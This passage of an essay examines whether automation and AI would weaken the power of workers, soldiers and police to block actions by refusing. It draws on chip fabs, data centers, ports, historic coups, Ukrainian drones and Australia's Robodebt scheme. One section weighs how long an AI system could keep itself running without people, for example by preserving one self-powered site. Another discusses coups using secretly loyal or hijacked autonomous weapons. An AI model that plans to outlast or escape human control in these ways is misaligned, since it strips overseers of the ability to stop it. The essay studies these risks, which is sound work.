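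Cotra thinks the incentive is much stronger than that. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and expertise that is hard to move out of Taiwan limits how quickly new factories can open elsewhere. She expects AI to be trained on what the specialists know, and she also expects systems that could learn an unfamiliar task by reading the textbooks, doing it badly at first and improving by trial and error.

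How fast an AI system could learn specialists' tacit knowledge depends partly on the factory. An advanced chip takes around three months to produce, so anyone who learns from finished chips, however capable, gets about four rounds of feedback a year. Engineers can test many steps separately and much sooner, and an AI system could run many trials at once. But it would still have to wait for finished chips to learn about problems caused by interactions between early and late steps. Tacit knowledge therefore seems likely to protect specialists' leverage for some time after AI has surpassed them in textbook knowledge, unless their employer has already recorded how they work.

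If workers in a chip factory refused to work, the supply of new processors would stop within months at the latest, but data centers could keep running the processors they had already installed.

Further back in the supply chain, stockpiles give the industry more time. Wafer makers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and most of the very pure quartz for these comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene shut the mines in September 2024, the larger producer took about two weeks to restart, and chip production continued because manufacturers had stockpiles. A two-week strike there would presumably have had as little effect. A year-long strike might be serious, but it would give buyers time to look for other sources.

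Mines also vary widely in how many people they need. In Western Australia, driverless trucks and trains already haul iron ore, though people still maintain them. Lee argues that a mine in Chile still needs someone on site, and his argument is strongest where the work is irregular. His other examples are logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fiber optic cable, and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. None of these jobs employs enough people to justify a special machine, and they are too far apart for one crew to cover.

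Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised a related difficulty. Chip companies have good reason to automate their own factories, but thousands of smaller suppliers have less. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would eventually do the suppliers' varied work too, much as language models learned many kinds of office work together. If she is right, people in these scattered jobs would keep their leverage longer than chip specialists, then lose it in many places at about the same time.

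### Keeping equipment running

If the 50 people who work at a typical Virginia data center spread their shifts evenly, only about a dozen would be in the building at any moment, because covering one post around the clock takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. Quartz lists their jobs as engineers, mechanics, heating and cooling technicians, security guards and people who watch the controls. According to JLARC's sources, about half are contract workers, whom an operator can replace by changing contractors.

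Estimates for the biggest sites are higher. Lightcast (2026), a labor market research firm, found a range of 50 to 400 permanent staff in several economic reports. In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, Pitcock (2026) estimates that a site typically has more than a thousand as operations grow. Josh Pitcock is a senior vice president at Oracle, which wants towns to welcome its data centers. His figure is much higher than the others, although a site can hold many buildings.

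Power plants vary even more in how many workers they need. A modern gas-fired plant may need a few dozen people, and many hydroelectric stations have nobody on site most of the time. An American nuclear plant employs roughly 500 to 800. Its reactor can run for 18 to 24 months between refuelings, but the company cannot legally operate it without licensed staff in the control room. If those staff refused to work, the company would have to either break the law or shut the plant down long before anything wore out.

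Operators have hoped for years to manage with fewer people. Ascierto (2021), in *Data center staff on-site*, expected automation to leave one technician or a handful in each data center, able to respond to many kinds of problem. By 2026, data centers had made little progress toward this. Donnellan and colleagues found that 53 percent of operators had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent a year earlier. Operators also trusted AI much more to detect faults than to act on them. Asked what they would let a well-trained AI system do, 71 percent would let it analyze sensor data and alarms, 31 percent would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits, and 16 percent would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment.

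In the best-known test of computers without attendants, Microsoft sank a sealed container of servers off the Orkney Islands in Scotland in 2018 and raised it two years later. Engineers could not go in to make repairs. Eight of the 855 servers failed, according to TechRadar, and Microsoft's *Project Natick* page puts the failure rate at one-eighth that of a comparison group on land. Microsoft's team had suspected that people contributed to failures on land by jostling equipment while replacing parts, as did oxygen, humidity and changes in temperature, Fortune (2020) reported.

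The comparison between the underwater and land servers was imperfect. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* raises the possibility that the team built extra protection into machines it knew it couldn't reach, and that the two groups differed in hardware or workload. The underwater servers were also kept in nitrogen, while those on land were probably in ordinary air. The container got its electricity from the shore, where people maintained the supply as usual. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary servers can run for two years with hardly any losses if somebody else keeps the power on.

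AI processors run hotter and harder than those servers did, and they seem to fail more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of them in 2024, unexpected faults, mostly in hardware, interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions by restarting the work, and people had to step in significantly only three times. But software can't replace a broken part. Without technicians, the number of working processors would have slowly fallen, and Meta could have kept training only until it had too few.

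Backup equipment also delays a shutdown. Equinix says in *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (2026) that its generators can power a whole facility for days or even weeks. Still, even with staff present, 47 percent of the organizations that Donnellan and colleagues surveyed had suffered a significant outage within three years. Of those, 89 percent thought better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it. Some of those outages would not happen in an empty building, because nobody would be there to make the mistake, but others would continue indefinitely without someone to fix them.

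People who write about AI risk disagree over how long AI systems could keep running if everyone stopped working or died. Some think the electricity supply would fail within days or weeks, and that even an AI system in control of ten thousand robots would struggle to last more than a few years or to make new chips. Others reply that solar panels keep working with almost no attention, and that hydroelectric and nuclear plants might run for weeks or months. Chips can last for decades, especially if unused, and warehouses hold many new ones. An AI system that had planned ahead could also let most of the grid fail and maintain a single site with its own power.

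Much of this disagreement is about what has to keep running. A national grid serves millions of customers and needs constant repair over a huge area, so weeks is a reasonable guess for how long it would work normally without people. A single data center next to a solar farm and a store of spare parts is much easier to keep running, so the optimists' estimate of years is plausible there. The estimate for nuclear plants is harder to believe, because reactors shut themselves down when conditions leave their normal range, and somebody has to decide that it is safe to restart them.

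A strike is also less severe than a world without people, because managers, contractors and workers who disagree with the strike could still do the most urgent repairs and put off the rest. But an organization that kept only one site going would have lost most of what it ran before. It might survive, but it could hardly govern a country or supply customers.

### Moving goods

Dockworkers have refused to handle military cargo several times in recent years. In June 2025, those at Fos-sur-Mer, near Marseille, would not load about 14 tonnes of links for machine-gun ammunition bound for Israel, and the ship left without the shipment. In October 2024, dockworkers at Piraeus in Greece stopped a container of ammunition bound for Israel. In Genoa in 2019, dockworkers would not load generators onto a Saudi ship because they believed the Saudi military would use them for its war in Yemen, and the ship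 left without the generators.

Each of these refusals held up a consignment, but there is no sign that any of them left an army short of supplies. A shipper can send a container from another port or by air, and a ship can change course. In November 2024, Spain's government refused to let a Maersk ship stop at Algeciras because it suspected the ship was carrying arms for Israel, and the ship went across the strait to Tangier. Mitchell made the same point about oil tankers. Dockworkers can stop a cargo completely only if colleagues in the alternative ports also refuse it, so unions in several Mediterranean ports have tried to coordinate.

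Dockworkers also need to know what they are loading. A container of ammunition links looks like any other container, and those at Fos learned what was in theirs because journalists had traced the shipment.

The dockworkers with the most leverage have sometimes chosen not to use it against the military. In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike over pay and automation, closing container ports on the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts for three days. The members had no quarrel with the armed forces, and their union had promised before the strike to keep loading military cargo.

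Their contract also bars fully automated terminals. Elsewhere, ports such as Rotterdam and Qingdao have terminals where driverless vehicles and remote-controlled or automatic cranes move the containers, although people usually still fasten them to the ship. In 2021, only about fifty terminals worldwide had this kind of automation, and they accounted for a small share of global terminal capacity. Converting an existing port takes years, so an employer could not do it in response to a strike.

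Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. The American company Aurora Innovation began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in the spring of 2025, but soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request. It planned to have a couple of hundred driverless trucks by the end of 2026, while the United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers. Long stretches of highway are the easiest part of the job to automate, and people still load, inspect and refuel the trucks at each end.

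Warehouses have many more robots. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, when it employed about 1.5 million people. Most of those robots carry shelves or packages across a flat floor, and people still do much of the picking and packing. Almost anyone can learn that work in days, so warehouse workers have about as little leverage as the parts carrier in a factory.

Lee is wary of assuming that a working machine will spread quickly. Six years before his debate with Cotra, he visited Starship, which makes small robots that deliver lunches along sidewalks at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are not everywhere. He attributes this to some mixture of the engineering needed to make them more reliable, the people needed to maintain them and thin profit margins. Similarly,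 he expects driverless taxis to take years to spread because companies have to build factories and get permission from regulators.

Automation will therefore take longer to replace drivers than the state of the technology suggests, at least in peacetime. A government that wanted driverless trucks to move supplies despite a strike would care less about thin margins, but it would still have to get the trucks built.

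### Using up what exists

An organization that cannot build anything new can still do a lot with what it has, which is enough for some purposes. Suppose it owns servers of evenly spread ages, retires each one after 41 months and does not replace it. It would still have about 71 percent of them after a year and 41 percent after two, so the losses would barely affect a plan that takes a few months.

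This example is too pessimistic for the organization. The AI industry has grown so fast that most of its servers are fairly new. Operators also replace many servers long before they stop working, because better ones have come out. Donnellan and colleagues report that the average time before replacement rose from about 36 months to 44 between 2015 and 2023, partly because Intel's new processors offered little improvement. An organization that could not buy newer machines would presumably keep its old ones even longer.

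Better software can also make up for lost hardware. Cotra notes that AI systems could at first increase their numbers by making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. If efficiency doubled in the year when the organization lost 29 percent of its servers, it could do about 41 percent more work at the end of the year than at the start, with no help from builders, miners or chip factories. She expects these gains to run out eventually, after which growth would require more machines.

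A refusal by construction workers can seriously threaten an organization whose competitors keep growing, even if all its existing machines still work. A company that stops expanding its data centers may lose customers to one that found willing builders, and a government may fall behind a rival state. An organization that already has all the computing power it needs for its immediate purpose has less to fear from a refusal, and by then most of the people who built its data centers will have moved on to other jobs.

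## Enforcement by soldiers and police

Armed force can break most of the refusals described so far, as it did at the Iraqi pumping station in 1948. An electrician who expects soldiers to enforce an order has much less power to refuse it than one who doesn't. The physical-labor argument therefore depends more on soldiers and police than on any other workers.

Even Iran's striking oil workers could not bring down the government until soldiers stopped obeying it. The government fell on February 11, 1979, after fighting broke out in Tehran and the military's commanders declared the armed forces neutral.

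A ruler who wants to force soldiers to obey needs other armed people to threaten them, and those people might disobey too. Fear can still keep everyone obedient if they all watch each other. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes people who hate a regime but obey it because they expect others to arrest anyone who doesn't. The regime is safe as long as they expect this. Armed robots would make it safer, because soldiers could no longer hope that the enforcers shared their doubts.

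Rulers' need for soldiers has also given ordinary people influence without mutiny. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research suggesting that governments extended the vote partly to get willing recruits for mass armies. He notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, and he expects even partial automation of armies to weaken this incentive to extend the vote. The timing also fits other explanations, including rulers' fear of revolution and their growing need for educated workers.

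### From the order to the person who carries it out

Suppose a president orders the army to clear protesters from a square. The defense minister passes the order to the general staff, whose lawyers may object. A general chooses the units, officers turn the order into tasks, and drivers bring the soldiers to the square. Sergeants tell them where to stand and when to fire. Afterwards, people have to take the prisoners away and guard them. An eviction involves fewer people, but a judge still has to sign the order, a police chief has to assign officers, and the officers have to enter the home and lead a family out.

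A general who refuses an order can stop thousands of soldiers for a while, but the president has to replace only one person. If most of the privates refuse, replacing them could take months, though a single private's refusal stops almost nothing.

Few soldiers or police need to refuse an order openly. They can ask for it in writing, arrive late, shoot over people's heads or report that a street is impassable. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) found in *Disaggregating Defection* that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticize the regime or withdraw their support. They also found that desertion and changing sides are more likely when the opposition is violent.

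Shirking works best when superiors can't see it. With a drone overhead, a camera on every uniform and an AI system to review the footage, a commander could tell which soldiers deliberately aimed high. AI could therefore weaken this kind of refusal well before it replaces any soldiers.

### Soldiers who refused and soldiers who obeyed

On the night of April 21, 1961, French paratroopers under several retired generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from negotiating Algeria's independence. The generals had some of the army's best fighting units, and many senior officers elsewhere waited to see who would win. However, most of the roughly 400,000 French soldiers in Algeria were conscripts. On April 23, de Gaulle forbade every soldier to obey the generals, in a broadcast that conscripts heard on their transistor radios. Many of them refused orders, stayed in barracks or disabled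 vehicles. Air crews flew transport planes to France. The revolt collapsed within five days.

On August 19, 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defense minister and the head of the KGB, announced that they had taken over from President Mikhail Gorbachev. They sent several thousand soldiers and hundreds of armored vehicles into Moscow. Tens of thousands of people gathered around the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin, the newly elected president of the Russian republic, was leading the opposition. The plan to storm the building relied on Alpha, an elite KGB unit. Alpha's officers refused, several army commanders also held back, and the assault never began. Three protesters died in a clash with armored vehicles before the troops withdrew on August 21. Accounts of who refused what conflict, partly because people wanted to be seen as having refused once the takeover had failed.

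In Beijing in 1989, the army obeyed, though not at once. Crowds blocked the first troops who came to enforce martial law in May, and the soldiers withdrew to the outskirts. Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his unit, the 38th Group Army, into the city. The leadership put other officers in charge, and a court later sentenced Xu to five years in prison. The 38th was among the units that shot their way toward Tiananmen Square on the night of June 3. Estimates of how many people they killed range from several hundred to several thousand.

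Russian soldiers did attack the parliament building in 1993. Yeltsin had dissolved the legislature, and its armed supporters had tried to storm the television center. His defense minister, Pavel Grachev, who had been one of the reluctant commanders in 1991, wanted the order in writing. Alpha balked again and negotiated the defenders' surrender, but by then a few tanks, crewed mostly by officers, had shelled the building. The official death toll for the crisis was about 150.

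Conscription alone doesn't explain these outcomes. It seems to have mattered in Algiers, where the conscripts wanted to go home and had little interest in the generals' cause. But China's army also had many conscripts, and Alpha's officers were professionals.

Pay doesn't reliably predict obedience either, since Alpha was a privileged unit and still refused. Pay probably matters more when soldiers would lose everything else along with it. Bahrain's government largely kept the country's Shia majority out of its security forces and recruited Sunnis from Pakistan and other countries, who depended on the ruling family for their jobs and homes. In 2011 these forces cleared a mainly Shia protest camp from the capital, and Saudi and Emirati forces arrived to support the government. Bahrain's forces had few relatives or neighbors in the crowd, which is the clearest difference between them and the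 soldiers who faced other Russians in Moscow.

Soldiers' expectations about one another explain more. Davidson relies on political scientist Naunihal Singh's book about coups, *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting each other, so they back whichever side they expect the rest of the military to back. De Gaulle told conscripts what to do in a broadcast, so each one knew that the others had heard the same thing. Xu refused more or less alone, and few soldiers in other units could have known about it.

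The soldiers who refused in 1961 and 1991 could also say they were obeying another authority. De Gaulle was the lawful president, and Yeltsin had just won an election. China's soldiers had no rival authority to follow, and in 1993 Yeltsin himself gave the orders. Davidson thinks American soldiers would be very hard to recruit for a coup because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too. They could appeal to the Constitution as their authority, although this helps less if courts and politicians disagree about what it requires.

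### How much defections matter

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. It counted security forces as defecting only when they failed on a large scale to carry out orders, which excluded ordinary desertion. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, such defections more than quadrupled the chances of full success.

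The exact figure is 4.44, which is the factor by which defections multiply the ratio of successes to failures. Leaving partial successes aside, suppose that campaigns without defections succeed once for every four failures, or 20 percent of the time. With defections, they would succeed about 4.4 times for every four failures, or about 53 percent of the time. This is a large improvement, but the chance of success would still be only slightly better than even.

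Security forces defected in about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of the successful violent ones, so nearly half of the nonviolent successes happened without such defections. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and bureaucrats sometimes changed sides when soldiers did not, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. A government that had replaced its bureaucrats with AI would have no bureaucrats to change sides, and its opponents would depend more on soldiers doing so.

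The 4.44 figure probably exaggerates the effect of refusal. If soldiers join whichever side they expect to win, some defections result from a campaign's success. Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections up to the end of each campaign, when its victory may already have been obvious, and they called their causal claims tentative. They had also expected nonviolent methods to produce more defections, but found no significant effect. Dahl and colleagues think earlier measures combined too many kinds of disloyalty, and have since published a dataset of security force disloyalty from 1970 to 2013.

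Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) expanded the article into an influential book with the same title, whose main claim is that nonviolent campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the book's main models and found no statistically significant advantage for nonviolence in several of them. The most detailed models covered only 134 campaigns, and adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the finding.

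Such failures are easy to miss, because historians seldom record a protest movement that the police crush in its first week. Dworschak cites a study by Fabrice Lehoucq that listed 13 missing South American campaigns, 11 of them nonviolent, of which only three had succeeded. The book's opening chapter, *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, had answered that historians overlook failed violent campaigns too. They do, but a failed armed revolt usually kills more people and so leaves more records.

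Crabtree and Holbein (2026) went further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, concluding that the book misreported some results and that its findings do not hold up under reasonable changes to the models. They add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. In August they defended their conclusion in a working paper whose title, as listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, describes the evidence as "surprisingly strong".

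This dispute is about whether nonviolence works better than violence, so it affects the finding on defections only indirectly. If the missing campaigns are mostly ones that obedient police crushed early, including them would strengthen the link between defection and success, but would also show that defections are rarer than they appear in the data. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, found that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2001, so the older figures may also overstate the chances of success today.

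### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Drones cause around 70 percent or more of battlefield casualties in Russia's war against Ukraine, according to 2025 estimates. Ukraine alone planned to make more than four million drones that year. Most are small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target by video. Some can fly the last few hundred meters by themselves after the pilot has picked the target.

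A drone crew usually has two to four people, one of whom prepares the explosives, and it relies on others to repair the aircraft and bring supplies. In 2025 Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that his forces made up about 2 percent of the military and accounted for about a third of the Russian targets it hit. If so, they hit roughly 25 times as many targets per person as the rest of the military. This gives people in drone units unusual leverage, but it also means that an army could do a great deal of killing with the cooperation of very few people.

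Ground robots are less common and mostly carry supplies and wounded soldiers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April 2026 that they had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months. A few carry weapons. A Ukrainian unit said that one of its robots, armed with a machine gun, held a position for about 45 days in 2025, but that its crew had to service and reload it about every two days.

In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade reported that drones and ground robots had captured Russian soldiers without help from infantry. The machines attacked a dugout until the men inside signaled that they wanted to surrender. The men then followed a drone on foot to the Ukrainian lines, where people took them prisoner. The robots could threaten to kill the soldiers, but could not have dragged them out or guarded them for long.

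These machines also depend on communications networks that another organization may run. In July 2025, a worldwide outage of the satellite internet service Starlink lasted about two and a half hours and disrupted Ukrainian drone operations along the front.

Ukraine remained badly short of soldiers. Its defense minister said in January 2026 that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that two million people were avoiding the draft. Around Pokrovsk in 2025, Russian soldiers in groups of two or three repeatedly slipped through gaps between Ukrainian positions, especially in fog, despite the drones overhead. The shortage gave Ukraine strong reason to replace soldiers with machines wherever it could, so its continued need for soldiers suggests that machines could not hold a front line on their own.

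### Surveillance and police robots

Surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or one employee or informer for every 58 people. A small staff can now do much of this work with cameras, phone records and AI.

Surveillance can provide information about protesters, but people still have to make the arrests. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi was well informed about the protests, and thousands of armed police, soldiers and militiamen were standing by, but the local commanders let the march go ahead. Surveillance is more effective when police are willing to act on it. In Moscow's metro, for example, facial recognition has identified known protesters, and officers have then stopped them in the stations.

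Police drones are in a similar position. The police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones ahead of officers since 2018. The department says the drones' pictures made a patrol car unnecessary in about a fifth of cases, but someone still had to go in the rest.

Ground robots have done less. By late 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and tactical teams in the United States and Canada were using Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, mainly to look into dangerous places before people went in. New York's police tried a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station from September 2023 until early 2024. It couldn't climb stairs, and officers had to accompany it.

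Police robots can also kill, but they still cannot handcuff a suspect who resists. In 2016, Dallas police used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot to carry an explosive to a gunman who had shot five officers dead, then detonated it, killing him. San Francisco's legislators voted in 2022 to let police use robots this way, but reversed the decision a week later after protests.

### Killing people and controlling them

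The work of enforcement falls into several tasks, and machines have taken over very different shares of them:

| Task | What machines can do in 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding someone | Identify faces, track phones, watch from the air | Install and repair equipment, check doubtful matches |
| Destroying a target | Fly to it and explode, sometimes without a pilot at the end | Choose targets, arm and launch drones |
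| Holding ground | Watch it and fire on people who enter | Occupy positions, reload and repair weapons |
| Searching a home | Look inside before officers enter | Open cupboards, question residents, collect evidence |
| Detaining someone | Watch cells and lock doors | Restrain, search, move, feed and treat prisoners |

Killing also takes fewer willing people than control does. Suppose each of ten soldiers has a 20 percent chance of being willing to carry out an order, whatever the others do. If the order is to shoot and one shooter is enough, the chance that at least one soldier will do it is 89 percent. If the order is to search every house in a street and this takes at least eight soldiers, the chance that enough will agree is about 1 in 13,000. Real soldiers influence one another, which narrows the gap, but finding eight willing soldiers is still harder than finding one.

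Controlling prisoners takes a lot of labor. In February 2025, thousands of New York State prison officers began an illegal strike over working conditions that lasted about three weeks. The state sent in several thousand National Guard soldiers to run the prisons and fired about 2,000 officers who refused to return. The cameras and electric locks kept working, but somebody had to bring the prisoners meals and medicine. The state won because it had people to replace the strikers, and soldiers were still working in its prisons long after the strike ended.

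A ruler can replace some of this work with the threat of killing. In the Ukrainian city of Kherson, Russian drone crews across the river have hunted civilians in streets, cars and buses. A United Nations commission reported in May 2025 that they had killed nearly 150 civilians in the area since the previous July, and concluded that the attacks were crimes against humanity intended to spread terror. Many residents have fled, and others seldom go outside. Ukraine still governs the city, however, and the drones can't collect taxes or make anyone go to work.

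The limits of these machines therefore protect people more when a ruler needs them to work. Killing them would defeat the ruler's purpose, and making them obey takes willing police and guards. If the ruler would be happy to see them leave or die, as in the situation Galtung described, a few drone crews may be enough.

### Whether a partly automated army could seize power

Forethought argues that a coup would not require a fully automated military. A few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening, so a modest number of autonomous weapons might be enough too. Someone could control those weapons if they put a leader's orders above the law, if a developer had made them secretly loyal, or if a hacker had taken them over.

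This argument assumes robots that can fully replace soldiers, but those in Ukraine can't. They need people to launch, reload and repair them, and any of those people could refuse. But the crews are small and often work far from the people they attack, so they may never have to face a crowd as the soldiers in Moscow did. An army with many drones needs fewer people to agree to an attack, even if the drones aren't fully autonomous.

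The coup Forethought describes also depends on the rest of the military staying out of it. Singh argues that soldiers stay out because they don't want to fight other soldiers, and because each unit that joins a coup makes the others think the coup will succeed. Both reasons are weaker when the coup uses robots. Most soldiers would presumably be less reluctant to shoot at a machine than at a comrade, and a machine that follows one person's orders is no evidence of what other soldiers think. However, robots would not be scared into backing down by a crowd, and soldiers who could not tell how many of the army's machines the coup leaders controlled might decide to wait.

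Machines like those of 2026 could probably help a small group capture a capital if most soldiers stood by. To run the country afterwards, the group would need police, guards and officials willing to work for it. They would find it harder to refuse than the conscripts in Algiers did, because the coup would already have succeeded and each would expect the others to comply.

Forethought therefore suggests reserving some of this work for humans. One of its more speculative proposals would bar fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and have the human army handle any human uprising at home. It also proposes that no one person should control too many of these weapons, that several companies should supply them, and that people should be able to shut them down remotely. Under these rules, a leader who wanted to use force at home would still have to persuade soldiers. However,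 the leader could first try to abolish the rules during a war or an emergency, which might require only a signature.

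## Actions that need few or no human hands

Abolishing a rule may take only a signature, and the same is true of many other things that governments and companies do to people. A person can lose a job, a pension or the use of a bank account when someone, or a computer, changes a record. These actions don't require builders, drivers or soldiers, so those workers can't block them by refusing to take part.

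### Three questions about any action

Three questions help to show how far the need for physical labor constrains an action:

1. Does the action end in a physical step?
2. Can existing equipment carry that step out?
3. Can the action wait until the organization finds willing people?

The first question is only about the physical work an action adds. Freezing a bank account adds none, because the bank's computers would be running anyway.

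If an action has a physical step, the organization may already own a machine that can do it. An electricity company with the right meters can cut off a home's power without sending anyone. The machine has to be in place already, because making and installing one would require people.

The third question matters when the organization does need people, because a refusal may stop an action that has to happen today but only delays one that can wait.

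| Action | Does it end in a physical step? | Can existing equipment do it? | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing an account | No | Not needed | Not relevant |
| Stopping a benefit | No | Not needed | Not relevant |
| Censoring a website | No, if filters are in place | Not needed | Not relevant |
| Tracking someone's phone | No | Not needed | Not relevant |
| Dismissing an employee | Only if the person won't leave | Partly, by canceling passwords and door cards | Usually |
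| Cutting off a home's electricity | Yes | Yes, with a remotely controlled meter | Usually |
| Evicting a family | Yes | No | Usually |
| Arresting thousands of protesters | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Building a factory | Yes | Partly, but people operate the machines | Yes, unless a rival is ahead |
| Fighting a war | Yes | Partly, with stocks of missiles and drones | An attacker can wait, a defender can't |

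An action that normally needs few human hands can need more when people resist it. A dismissal normally takes an email. In March 2025, the Trump administration dismissed most of the board of the United States Institute of Peace by email, but the institute's staff would not let the new leadership into the building, and the new leadership entered with the help of police.

Evictions and mass arrests both need officers in person, but refusals do much more to prevent a mass arrest. If two officers won't evict a family, their chief can send two others next week. A chief who wants to clear a square needs hundreds of officers at once, and the protesters may have won by the time enough officers agree. Refusals would also matter more if the chief wanted to evict a whole district.

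An action that needs few people may still fail. In January 2011, the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to disconnect the country, and within hours nearly all of its networks were offline. The protests continued, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to demand money from people who had received social security benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, worked like this:

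1. The system took a person's income for a whole year from tax records.
2. It divided that income evenly among the year's 26 fortnights.
3. It compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to show that they had not underreported their income.
5. If they failed to show this, the department demanded repayment.

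The averages were wrong for anyone whose income varied. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then lost her job and lived on benefits until the end of June. She earned A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She had correctly reported no income while on benefits, but the system would count A$1,000 of unreported income in each of those 13 fortnights.

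The Department of Human Services had long compared tax records with what people reported, but staff used to look into the differences. Each year they reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacting the people concerned and asking employers for details if necessary. From September 2016, the new system sent out 20,000 notices a week. A royal commission later investigated the scheme. According to its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department wanted to reduce its staff's role and preferably eliminate it.

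The figures still needed checking, and the department left this to the people who received the notices. They had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department had advised them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. It deliberately left the phone number of the team responsible out of its letters. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of people had got in touch, and the system used averages for those who didn't. By late January 2017, it had raised debts in this way against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had dealt with.

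Collecting the money also took little labor. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes how the department automatically reduced people's benefits if they did not agree to a repayment plan within 28 days. It took money from former recipients by sending legal notices, the vast majority of them computer-generated, to banks and the tax office. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

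Some of the department's employees objected. One told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts, and a summary of the complaint said that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that others told the commission they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that some left the public service. Before Robodebt, a caseworker who thought a debt was wrong could have declined to raise it. The automated system didn't need a caseworker's agreement, so resigning in protest did not stop it from raising debts.

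The scheme always needed some people. Its online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries. But if those staff had refused to work, the computer could have kept sending notices, and people with wrong debts would have found it even harder to get help.

Lawyers stopped Robodebt, but it took them years. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. Members of an administrative tribunal later canceled some debts, but the government corrected only those cases and carried on with the rest. The national ombudsman investigated in 2017 and found that the system followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues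 while they were preparing the proposal and that another had intentionally misled the ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

In 2019, two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The department recalculated the first recipient's debt as zero, hoping this would end the case, but it also asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for an opinion. The Solicitor-General advised in September that averages alone could not prove a debt. The government settled the second case and announced in November that it would stop relying on averages alone.

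The check here came from people who do office work, including lawyers and judges, and not from manual workers refusing to act. It depended on the government being willing to obey the law once its own lawyer had explained it. A government could replace its lawyers and caseworkers with AI systems that never raised such objections. The remaining check would then be outside courts, which act only when somebody brings a case.

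Stopping the scheme did not undo all the harm. The government refunded the money, and in June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved up to A$475 million in compensation, on top of a 2021 settlement of about A$112 million. The court also noted many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review, that departments let independent experts see the rules behind those decisions, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. These measures would replace part of what caseworkers used to do. They are also needed outside debt collection, because Australia was still automating some decisions to suspend benefits when the commission reported, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal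 Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

### Frozen accounts in Canada

At the end of January 2022, hundreds of trucks and other vehicles drove into Ottawa to protest vaccination requirements and blocked the streets around parliament for about three weeks. The police were outnumbered. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) recounts that the provincial police asked for 1,800 more officers. Alberta, which had a blockade at the American border, asked the federal government for people and equipment to move about 145 vehicles.

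Moving a truck takes a heavy tow truck and a driver, and many towing companies refused to help. Some owners sympathized with the protest, while others were afraid of threats or of losing truckers' business.

On February 14, the government declared a public order emergency, which let it compel towing companies to help, according to Unpublished's *Federal Court of Appeal decision on use of Emergencies Act expected Friday* (2026). It also ordered banks and other financial firms to stop serving anyone involved in the prohibited protests. The federal police gave the banks a list of names. The list covered people influential in the Ottawa protest and vehicle owners or drivers who would not leave, but not donors, according to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022).

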